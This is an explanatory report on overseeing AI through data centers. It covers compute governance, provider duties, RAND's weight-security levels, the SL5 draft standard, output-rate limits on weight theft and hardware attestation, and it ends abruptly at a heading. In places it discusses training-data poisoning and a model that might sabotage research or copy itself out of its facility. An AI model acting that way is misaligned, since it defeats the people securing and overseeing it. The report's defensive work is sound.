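# Governing AI at the data center: cloud security, the location and use of computing power, and incident reports

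## AI data centers and who controls them

A data center is a building or campus that houses, powers, cools and connects computers. In an AI data center, a large share of those computers contain AI chips (also called accelerators or GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100, which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. Companies develop their models in these data centers and run them there for customers. The most advanced models need tens of thousands of chips working together, and few companies can afford a site of that size. Governments have therefore begun to use data centers to oversee AI, through rules for the buildings, the machines in them and the firms that rent those machines out.

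AI data centers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the learned numbers also called weights, and a large run can last for weeks. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions, such as a chatbot's reply to a question. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research (including training), according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware.

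Engineers measure both kinds of work in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The total for a job is the product of four quantities:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × share of the peak that the job reaches

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) estimates that training AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. The EU's AI Act uses the same unit, placing extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

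### Inside the facility

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing environment into four zones. The scheme comes from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone holds the AI chips. Several chips sit in one computer, or node. Very fast links join the chips within a rack, and a second network joins the racks, so the whole cluster can work on one job. Memory stacked beside each chip holds the model's weights for quick access while the chip is working. At this density, hardware fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed node can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore save the model's state frequently, so copies of a valuable, half-finished model keep moving from the computing zone into storage.

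That storage is the second zone. It contains the raw training data (text, video, documents), the processed data and the models. Most of this sits in cheap bulk storage, with faster disks for whatever the chips will use next. The zone also takes in data from outside and may share models with outside parties.

All of this traffic passes through the access zone, which checks the identity of users and administrators. In a facility that serves the public, it also hosts an "AI gateway", software that receives requests, routes them to the right servers, limits their rate and can filter their content. Operators often have to log requests and responses there. Separate machines handle bulk transfers, and a high-security site can cap the speed at which data leaves.

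Administrators use the management zone to assign jobs, configure machines, control accounts and watch the logs for anything unusual. The division into zones is useful for governance because weights sit mainly in the computing and storage zones, so protecting them has to start there, while most records of who did what come from the access and management zones.

Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. Their text is mainly an analysis of threats. It is still a draft, and the comment period closed on 25 September 2026.

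### Who owns, who rents and who can stop

The diagram of zones shows one operator, but real sites tend to have several. At the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Lancium, a data center site developer, leases out the 900 acres and supplies the power infrastructure, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. A joint venture of the builder Crusoe, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and Primary Digital Infrastructure is developing the eight buildings, according to Crusoe (2025). JPMorgan Chase arranged the construction loans, and a single tenant leases the whole campus long-term, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). Press reports quoted by the commentator Siegler identify the tenant as Oracle and give the lease term as 15 years.

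Oracle also owns the chips, which it bought from Nvidia, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site, as of 1 November 2026, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The computing equipment draws 824 megawatts, and the capital cost is about $31 billion. These figures are partly estimates, because Epoch AI inferred when the last two buildings opened from the pace of the earlier ones, without confirmation from Oracle. At its theoretical peak of 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, the campus would pass the revoked US order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours. Training reaches only part of that peak, so it would probably take a day or two.

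The table lists what each party can observe and stop, based on what that party physically holds. Their contracts may narrow these abilities.

| Party | At Abilene | Can observe | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Orders and deliveries | Further sales |
| Owner of the building | The Crusoe joint venture, on Lancium's site | Power draw, cooling, people entering | Power, cooling and entry, within the lease |
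| Chip owner and compute provider | Oracle | Which chips are in use and for how long, power, network traffic | The customer's access, or the machines themselves |
| AI developer | OpenAI | Code, data, weights, users' requests and the model's answers | A training run, a model, a user's account |
| End user | A person or firm using ChatGPT | Their own requests and answers | Their own use |

Most proposals for governing AI at the data center concern the compute provider, the company that rents out the computing power. Oracle's standard cloud agreement (the June 2023 version for the Bahamas) illustrates a provider's ordinary powers. Oracle may suspend a customer that it believes is using the service for an illegal act, has broken the acceptable-use policy or poses a significant threat to the service. It continuously monitors the service for such problems, but it does not monitor software that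 customers bring with them, which would normally include an AI developer's model. OpenAI presumably negotiated its own terms with Oracle, which may differ.

Providers do use these powers. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reports that the company disabled a set of services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry in September 2025. According to Smith's statement, as quoted in Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, the company did not open the customer's content. It reviewed its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. A provider can therefore act against an account without reading what is in it. But Microsoft started looking only after The Guardian published allegations about an Israeli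 military unit. Its business records were enough to support a suspicion raised by journalists, but forming such a suspicion unprompted is much harder.

The division of labor at Abilene is common among AI developers, though not universal. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Most of these are hyperscalers, which are very large general cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle as hyperscalers. CoreWeave and Crusoe are neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Crusoe moved from cryptocurrency mining to running its own cloud platform (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Bisnow reported that while Crusoe was raising money for Abilene, its leaders acknowledged that they had never built anything close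 to that size.

Other developers use clusters they built themselves. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory rely mainly on their parent companies' chips, so the provider and developer are the same firm, and any oversight by the provider is self-supervision. SpaceX, which develops AI models in its own data centers, now also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A law that assigns duties to "the provider" or "the developer" has to specify how those duties apply when one company is both, or when it rents capacity to a competitor.

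### Why computing power looks governable

The argument for governing AI through computing power, or "compute," starts with chips being physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are information that people can copy and nobody can reliably take back. Heim and colleagues name four properties that support this argument. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. Compute is excludable because whoever sells or rents it out can refuse a particular customer. It is quantifiable in chips, operations per second or total operations. And its supply chain is concentrated, because only a handful of companies, and at some steps only one, can design the chips, make them or build the machines that make them.

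The claim that AI compute can be counted has held up fairly well. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a worldwide tally that Epoch AI assembled from financial reports and analysts' estimates. Ownership has become more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, which does not include every owner, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It is harder to establish who uses the chips. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers. The median estimates for the five developers in that study add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents,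 so well over half of the world's AI compute appears to serve users other than these five.

Heim and colleagues raise several objections to their own case. Algorithms and chips keep improving, so a given capability needs less computing power each year and becomes easier to hide. They answer that as long as larger training runs yield better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with conspicuous amounts of computing power. That answer is reasonable for dangers that first appear at the frontier, but it offers little against a dangerous capability that was at the frontier three years ago and now needs little computing power. Specialized models are a problem from the start. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at its task using little computing power, and a threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

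The remaining political objection is that controlling large amounts of compute gives officials or companies power over others, which they could abuse. Wider access to usage records also makes leaks more likely. The proposed safeguards are to limit controls to very large-scale AI computing, revise the thresholds regularly and give those affected a way to go to court.

### Four roles for compute providers

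*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists duties for compute providers. It draws on the examples of banks, which must identify their customers and look into suspicious payments, and airlines, which check passengers and can refuse to board them. Compute providers can similarly act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. The paper assesses the feasibility of these roles using interviews with providers and published privacy policies, and finds that it varies considerably from role to role.

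As a securer, the provider guards the premises, keeps the machines' low-level software up to date, separates customers from one another and runs the firewalls. The customer is responsible for its own staff, accounts and data, so neither can protect a model alone. The authors thought these measures were adequate against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups.

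Record keeping is the easiest of the four because providers already track who rented which hardware, and for how long, for billing. After an incident, these records can link a model to the people who trained it. Under this proposal, keeping records would not generally mean reporting them. In most cases, the data would stay with the provider until a law or warrant required its release.

Verification takes more work because the provider has to actively check something. If a developer declares that it used its chips for several small models, none large enough to fall under a reporting rule, the provider can compare that claim with its records of the hardware and hours used. The paper rates three checks as feasible or likely feasible: who the customer is, whether a very large job is training or inference, and how many operations it consumed. Cloud services are generally designed so that providers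 cannot inspect a customer's code and data. The paper finds no way to verify the type of training data or the tests a developer ran on its model without that access, though special hardware might one day allow it.

Enforcement has the same limit. Providers can easily cut off an account, and routinely do, but to cut off a particular model, such as one spreading from computer to computer like a worm, a provider would have to know which of the programs on its machines is the model.

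These ratings date from early 2024. The scheme is conceptual and still needs legal work. The authors concede that customers with a strong motive will disguise what they do, and that strict rules in one country may push customers' work into another.

### Three kinds of tool

Governments and companies now use or propose three kinds of tool at the data center. Security standards set requirements for protecting the facility and the models inside it. A second group of tools deals with where AI computing happens, for whom and for what. These include checks on chip location and customer identity, estimates of what a cluster is doing, and a US rule on remote access (the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network) that took effect on 19 November 2026. Incident reports are meant to inform authorities of what went wrong.

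Controls at the data center are narrow because they act on machines and accounts. A provider can often tell training from inference, since a cluster that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while one in training mostly reads data stored on site. But the provider can't tell from traffic volume or the electricity bill whether a model is helping with homework or a cyberattack. The developer can tell by checking its logs, and an incident report can alert an authority, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. Rules on what a model may do, or on the tests it must pass before release, therefore have to bind the developer directly. The data center can help a regulator identify the developers to whom those rules apply.

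## Protecting model weights: security levels and standards

Security work at AI data centers concentrates on model weights because a thief who copies them avoids the expense of training a model, and the developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or take it back. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights, adds that the thief can remove the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently,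 citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Secrets, sabotage and outages

Developers' secrets also include the techniques and know-how that make one developer's models better than another's. This knowledge takes up far less space than weights. It is kept in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal it and proposes five levels of protection. The main principle is to divide the knowledge so that few employees have all of it. At the top two levels, that could mean isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication.

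A saboteur can damage a model without stealing its weights, for example by slipping harmful examples into the training data. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that researchers found the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a large language model is nearly constant, however large the training set is. Thiergart expects sabotage to remain a danger even when rivals have equally good models and no reason to steal. She argues that if AI systems come to do most AI research, a developer that loses weeks to sabotage might never catch up, though she concedes that nobody knows how long a recovery would take.

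The crudest aim is to shut the site down. Encryption and access controls cannot stop a cheap drone from hitting a building whose address is public. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by debris from a downed drone according to Help Net Security, and by a nearby strike according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). The attacks caused regional outages. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among its possible military targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion Stargate data center in the UAE but did not carry out that threat.

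An attacker can also cause an outage through the cooling system. WilmerHale, a law firm, points to an attack in October 2026 on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which had to throw away their stock. Data centers depend on similar controllers, and their chips would overheat or shut down without cooling.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover of the site. The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each of five classes of attacker. RAND generally placed a defense in the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

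| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
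| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good security practices, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and encrypted storage. They do not include protection against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that do not also run less secure software. Outside a sealed room, even authorized staff cannot read the files directly and must use software that offers a few narrow functions, such as accepting and returning text. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 access the weights directly in an isolated network, and 20 make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive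 code. Outside specialists test the defenses, sometimes by acting as a disloyal employee would.

At SL4, the developer assumes that a state has a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, so it stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and encrypted processing protects the weights while the chips use them. There are four independent layers of defense, up from two at SL3. The developer also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

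SL5 doubles the layers again, to eight. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Guards or colleagues supervise everyone who enters, engineers verify key hardware components by mathematical proof, and suppliers must be in-house or extremely reliable. RAND compares the required protection with the US government's rules for top secret intelligence. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

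The scale summarizes the opinions of experts, who broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The levels are therefore more reliable for ranking effort than for predicting which attacks will fail.

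RAND has since made parts of the scale more concrete. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 of the more feasible attacks and estimates that an organization can put them in place within 6 to 12 months. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revises the verdict on SL5 for data centers that only run finished models, which it considers possible to build today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Such sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training is harder to secure this way because researchers keep changing the code.

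### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder case. They wrote this preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI developers, data center companies and government. The group began work in March 2025 and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

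It is intended mainly for a developer close to automating AI research. It predicts that such a company will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and a model used internally doesn't need an internet connection. It also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. Many defenses against spies would also help against a disloyal model, but version 0.1 contains no measures specifically for one.

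The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. Each control is a general requirement with blanks, and an overlay fills them in for a particular setting and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to authorize certain actions but lets the organization choose which actions. The draft applies this rule to operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to hold the highest internal clearance for work on the weights. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can use the overlay to see what it would have to change. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and chip design.

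The outer part of the design is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can join several sites, including offices, through encrypted links. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines have direct access to the protected weights. Training, inference and research into a model's internals happen there. Enclave machines run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so a researcher cannot try out an idea by typing in a few lines of code. Experiments that AI models devise run elsewhere on the network, on confined machines with few privileges. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves.

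The building requirements are based on ICD 705, the US rules for rooms in which officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. Shielding blocks radio signals and special equipment smooths the power supply, because a spy can learn about a computer's work from its electromagnetic emissions or its use of electricity. People enter through two doors, one of which opens only when the other is shut. They may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and two people with the highest clearance must always be present.

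Data from outside is still a weak point. A developer needs enormous amounts of it for training, and any of it could contain poisoned examples. The draft requires all of it to stay in a separate staging area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. According to the draft, the best detection methods available are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, so this requirement depends partly on research that has yet to succeed.

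### How long a theft takes

Suppose that the other defenses fail and an attacker controls a machine inside the enclave. The remaining obstacle is a limit, built into the hardware, on how much data can leave per second. The time needed to steal a model is

time in seconds = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

Transferring one terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice.

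A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND warns that a model can still perform well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which cuts the size to a quarter if the original used 16. Many models also consist of parts that work on different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The table applies both reductions to a one-terabyte model. The slowest rate, 400 kilobytes per hour, is an example from RAND.

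| Outgoing rate | Full copy (1 terabyte) | 4-bit copy (250 gigabytes) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

RAND recommends planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to calculate its own rate from the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

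RAND's examples differ widely in strictness. It suggests keeping the total output below 1 percent of the weights per year, which a rate of 400 kilobytes per hour easily meets for a terabyte of weights. But it also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, or a complete 4-bit copy of the weights in five months. Fifty employees are unlikely to conspire to do this, but a hacker who took over the account system could do it without their help.

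How much an output limit hampers legitimate use depends on who uses the model. English text takes up about six bytes per word, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 words per second, which is plenty for a research team reading a model's answers. A public chatbot sending ten words per second to each of a million people at once would need about 480 megabits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of data could leave in under five hours. This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by sending out only final answers or summaries. They accept that the method works only while models are much larger than the outputs people need from them.

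Output limits also conflict with the trend toward training one model across several data centers. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber for this purpose. Under the SL5 draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft raises the possibility of exchanging updates this way once a day for some kinds of training, but it calls the idea speculative and invites alternatives. Without a better method, a developer at SL5 might have to train each model at a single site.

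A limit on how fast data can leave a network can protect a terabyte of model weights, but not a training secret a few lines long, which would get out in a fraction of a second. Developers have to protect those secrets mainly by restricting who knows them.

### What ordinary standards miss

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, and NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is a first step toward them. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers and find that there are no established standards or guidelines specifically for AI data centers yet. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. The foundation applies widely used standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO 27001 and the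 auditing scheme SOC 2, to a data center that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It considers the standards sound for the settings they were written for, but finds several gaps in how they cover this kind of data center.

Both analyses emphasize management controllers, small computers on the servers' motherboards that let staff restart, update or repair a machine remotely. They work independently of the main operating system and can change how the machine starts up. An attacker who takes over a controller may be able to alter the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. Because the controllers share a management network, the foundation warns that a break-in there could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends isolating that network, treating it as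 one of the most sensitive parts of the site and vetting firmware suppliers.

The fast links between chips create a different problem because they are hard to monitor. Ordinary network security inspects traffic as it enters or leaves a network, or as it passes between sections. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips, over links with no inspection points and at speeds that common monitoring tools may be unable to handle. An intruder who is already inside can therefore be hard to detect.

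If an operator does not clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can corrupt a model by disturbing a chip's memory to change stored values, which can badly reduce the model's accuracy. Faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results without any error message, which probably makes it harder to tell whether a damaged model was sabotaged.

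The foundation also says that existing standards do not adequately cover the protection of checkpoints, the copies of a model that operators save during training. It recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the most privileged systems. It also wants a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft and the poisoning of a training run.

Guo and Tomlinson base several recommendations on the way companies run AI. They recommend that operators log users' requests and the model's answers, partly to detect distillation, in which a rival imitates the model by training its own on the answers, without access to the original's weights. Every user, device and program should continuously prove its identity. A secure component in each machine should check software before it runs, and a person should approve a model before it goes into public use.

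Guo and Tomlinson discuss disloyal staff and compromised suppliers as threats, but their draft leaves both to separate work, along with the building and its utilities. The drone strikes in the Gulf and the attack on supermarket refrigeration would both fall outside its scope. A site could therefore follow the final version closely and still be easy to disable.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a specification from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards organization. The specification prohibits remote access to accounts with full control of a machine, calls for separation between customers who share a chip, and provides for verifiable records of how a developer built and trained a model. Those records could protect the model and help investigators after an incident.

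### Who has to comply, and who checks

All these standards are harder to apply when a site is split among several companies. The foundation's analysis assumes a single owner and user, which does not fit a site like Abilene. RAND wrote its measures for the AI developer, but a developer that rents its chips cannot shield the walls or replace the management controllers itself and has to obtain those measures by contract. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way problem of trust in which users want their data kept private, model owners want to protect their weights from the operator, and the operator has to protect its machines from both. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft makes security a shared responsibility but gives operators more of the practical duties.

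The US standards are largely voluntary. Mondaq describes SP 800-239 as voluntary for the private sector, and NIST does not require organizations to use the overlays to SP 800-53 that it is developing for AI systems. But contracts can make such documents binding. Mondaq notes that procurement rules already require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, and expects that the rules may also require SP 800-239 once NIST completes it. A developer that sells to the government could then face requirements that a purely commercial competitor does not.

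WilmerHale's November 2026 overview lists federal duties that already apply to data centers, including government review of foreign investment and of property deals near sensitive sites, the Justice Department's Data Security Program, and export controls. These rules restrict who may own a facility and who may obtain its data or technology, but they do not grade the protection of weights as RAND's scale does. Some laws require developers to report a theft of weights, which is a separate duty from preventing one.

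Outsiders have little evidence of which level each developer has reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well behind the rest. She stressed that this was her own impression and that the companies did not publish this information. The estimate is now well over a year old. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she had a professional interest in the subject but also unusual access to the companies' security staff.

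A claim to have reached a level would also be difficult to verify. RAND says its 2024 benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They require outside reviews from SL2 upward, but the reviewers look for weaknesses and do not award a certificate. Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, a job that a government official does for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The company also grants its own clearances. Thiergart and colleagues list private vetting among their open questions and doubt whether it can match a government's. Self-accreditation raises a similar doubt, because the person who approves the site works for a company that loses money while the site stands idle.

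### The cost of building early

The strictest measures would slow research considerably. Scientists could no longer try out code directly on a protected model, and each new program would first have to be tested and signed. Thiergart warned in 2025 that dividing up information as strictly as secret US government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She argued that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center. The later SL5 draft reflects the last concern by letting city offices connect to the outer network if they meet the same physical requirements.

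Responding to an attack is expensive too. The foundation points out that lost computing time complicates any decision to isolate a cluster. Abilene's estimated capital cost of $31 billion, spread over an assumed working life of five years, comes to about $17 million a day before electricity. A security team that wanted to halt such a site for a week because it suspected an attack would have to justify more than $100 million in capital costs for idle equipment.

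Proponents of SL5 reply that developers who wait would be unable to adopt it when they need it. Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers cannot add secure buildings, trustworthy hardware and trained staff at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop a security feature, so customers have to ask for it before the design is settled. A developer that prepares now can continue ordinary research and switch to the strict rules only when its models become dangerous enough to need them.

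That reply is convincing for walls, radio shielding and chip design. It would be very hard to enclose a working computer hall in shielding, and impossible to add a missing circuit to a finished chip. The reply is less convincing for rules about signed code or divided knowledge, because a company can adopt those later, and they slow research as soon as they apply. Building early also means building to a specification that may change. Version 0.1 says that new evidence could change its requirements, and it leaves open whether encrypted links between sites can withstand a state attacker. A multi-site network designed around the current version could therefore fail to meet a later one.

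Thiergart proposes that governments share the burden by offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a given security level. An independent inspector would need to verify the level, since companies could otherwise get the benefits by assessing themselves.

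## Proving what runs on a rented machine: confidential computing and attestation

An AI developer that rents its computers depends on people and software outside its control. Encryption can protect files on a disk and data on a network, but a processor has to decrypt them to work on them. The model's weights and the users' prompts then sit unencrypted in memory, where the provider's administrators can ordinarily read them. A draft of the *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), by the US research organization MITRE, lists the people a cloud customer has to guard against: an administrator at the provider (or a hacker with an administrator's powers), another customer on the same machine, and an insider on the customer's own side.

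Confidential computing relies on hardware features to protect data while a processor is using it. Remote attestation lets the customer check from a distance that these features are switched on and that the machine has started the right software.

### Duties that fall between provider and customer

Confidential computing changes how the provider and customer split security duties. The customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, but must now verify the machine.

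The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises customers to harden their programs against a hostile host, encrypt everything that leaves the protected region and hand over secrets only after a successful attestation check. It advises providers to let customers verify every piece of software that runs from power-on until the customer's own program starts.

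In October 2025, ANSSI found that no cloud provider allowed this for confidential virtual machines, the common product in which the protected region holds a whole operating system. The provider usually supplies the firmware that starts the virtual machine, and customers often cannot inspect or replace it. The provider also supplies a virtual security chip that records the later stages of start-up, and some providers run this chip outside the protected region. A dishonest administrator could insert code at any of these points, and even a customer who took every available precaution might not notice.

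Many customers keep their encryption keys in the cloud provider's own key service, so they still have to trust the provider, however well the hardware protects the memory. Uploading their own key doesn't help, because the provider's service still handles it. Using a key service run by another company removes that dependence, but then the model goes offline if either company, or the link between them, fails.

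Confidential computing does not protect a customer who chooses a weak password or installs a faulty program, and the provider can still turn the machine off.

### From the key in the chip to the key for the model

ANSSI and Nvidia describe the process in similar terms. Nvidia's account is by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, which covers its two most widely used recent generations of AI chip (the H100 is a Hopper chip and the B200 a Blackwell). For a developer that wants to run an encrypted model on a rented machine, the steps are roughly these:

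1. At the factory, the chip maker places a secret key inside each chip. It also certifies the matching public key, which lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the machine starts, the GPU loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The processor sets aside memory for the customer's virtual machine and encrypts it with a key that neither the hypervisor nor an administrator can obtain.
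4. The processor measures the software that the virtual machine starts with. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
5. The processor and the GPU agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU keeps the customer's data in its own protected memory.
6. The chips issue signed reports, or attestations, that give their model, firmware version, security settings and measurements.
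7. A verifier, run by the developer or by somebody it trusts, checks the reports.
8. If the check succeeds, a key service sends the decryption key to the software in the protected region, which unlocks the weights.

The rule in the last two steps comes down to three conditions:

release the key only if the signature is genuine, measured fingerprint = expected fingerprint, and firmware version ≥ oldest acceptable version

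Each of these checks is necessary. Altered software on a genuine chip could send the weights to a thief, and the right software on an unprotected machine would leave the weights readable in memory. Old firmware may contain flaws that attackers already know. The attestation report can also include a key for an encrypted channel, so an impostor who replays someone else's report cannot read the reply.

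The order matters because the provider can read the initial software before it starts, so that software must contain no secrets. The weights stay encrypted until the check is over. When the customer shuts down the virtual machine, the chips destroy their temporary keys.

### What the signature proves

A valid attestation proves that a chip holding a genuine key measured certain software with the protection switched on, but not that the software is free of flaws. If the developer has approved a program with a flaw that leaks the weights, every check will still succeed.

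The measurement also may not cover everything that runs. ANSSI warns that a virtual machine can load more code after start-up that does not appear in the attestation report. The usual remedy is a chain in which each program checks the next before starting it. In practice, the chain often ends once the operating system has loaded, before the customer's AI software starts.

Attestation also cannot show what the work is for. The software that serves a chatbot has the same fingerprint whether users ask for recipes or malware, because their requests arrive after the measurement. Adding the weights to the measurement would identify the model but would not show how it will behave.

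Attestation also shifts a good deal of trust to the chip maker, since anyone who obtained its keys could forge reports. Outsiders have trouble checking the maker's work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct how Nvidia's system fits together and describe it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. According to ANSSI, as of October 2025 none of the main processor platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

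### The cost in speed

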